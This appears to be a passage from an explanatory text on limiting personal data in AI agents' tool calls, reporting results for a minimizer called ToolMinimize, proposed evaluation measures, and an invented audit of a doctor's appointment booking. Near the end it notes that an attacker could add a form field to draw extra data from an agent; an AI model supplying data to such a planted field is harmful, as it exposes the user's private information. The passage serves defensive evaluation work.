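In a preliminary test with three models, 81 to 88 percent of tool calls included unnecessary personal data. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered this to between 36 and 76 percent. On 307 calls from live models, *ToolMinimize* cut the exposure score by 81 to 92 percent, with a typical delay of under 2 milliseconds. On 25 public tools without annotations, it cut the score by 79 percent.

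These reductions cover only the data that the software detected. The basic version found 44 percent of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding a language tool raised this to 74 percent. The software also found personal data in 4 of 20 harmless requests and rewrote 2 of them.

The calls remained valid in every live test, but a valid call doesn't always do what the user wanted. When the researchers ran 20 tasks from start to finish with simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four involved maps without annotations, and the software had removed addresses the maps needed.

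The score is also a poor guide to how serious a single disclosure is. It barely correlated with three models' ratings of harm, partly because those models rated nearly every call as serious. The basic version gives an email a score of 0 if its body is a necessary field, whatever the user's assistant has written there. An optional check by a language model catches unnecessary details in such fields but adds about 0.8 seconds per call.

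### Measuring the whole system

Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of least-privilege systems should measure more than how many attacks the systems stop. They propose several other measures, four of which apply directly to context provisioning.

| Measure | What to count for the appointment |
|---|---|
| False denials | Facts the booking required but the filter withheld |
| User burden | Questions the user had to answer |
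| Delay | Time spent on filtering and waiting for answers |
| Preserved audit trail | Decisions an auditor can still trace after compaction or a handoff to another agent |

Researchers almost always leave false denials out of their evaluations, according to Surapani and colleagues, although a system that denies everything gets a perfect score for stopping attacks. In a comparison in *ToolMinimize*, for example, one method blocked any call that would send highly sensitive data to an outside company. It left less exposure than *ToolMinimize* did, but it gave the agent a usable call in only 3 percent of scenarios, because nearly all of them contained such data.

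### An audit of the doctor's appointment

Suppose the minimizer passed on four of the 26 facts, and the assistant booked the appointment after asking the user one question. An invented audit might look like this:

| Fact | Filter's decision and ground | What happened later | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and phone number | Passed on, needed for booking | The clinic's form required both | Correct |
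| Age | Passed on, clinics often ask | The form asked for it | Correct |
| Allergies | Passed on, "relevant to health care" | The assistant never used them | Possible over-provision |
| Home address | Withheld, "not needed to reserve a slot" | The form required it, and the user approved | Under-provision |
| Medications | Withheld, not needed to reserve a slot | Nobody asked for them | Correct for this booking |
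| Religion | Withheld, unrelated to the task | Nobody asked for it | Correct |

The auditor doesn't need to run a replay for the address, because the form wouldn't submit without it. The auditor should still confirm that the form belonged to the clinic, since an attacker could have added the field. If the field was genuine, the user had to answer one question because of the filter's mistake.

The allergies are harder to judge. The assistant didn't use them this time, but another clinic might ask for them. The reason given for sharing them, "relevant to health care", is also suspiciously broad, since it would justify passing on the user's entire medical history. The auditor could look at real booking forms, which would take much less work than running thousands of simulated bookings with and without the allergies. If none of 150 randomly chosen clinics asks for allergies, the chance that the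 next one will is probably below 2 percent, and the filter should stop passing them on.
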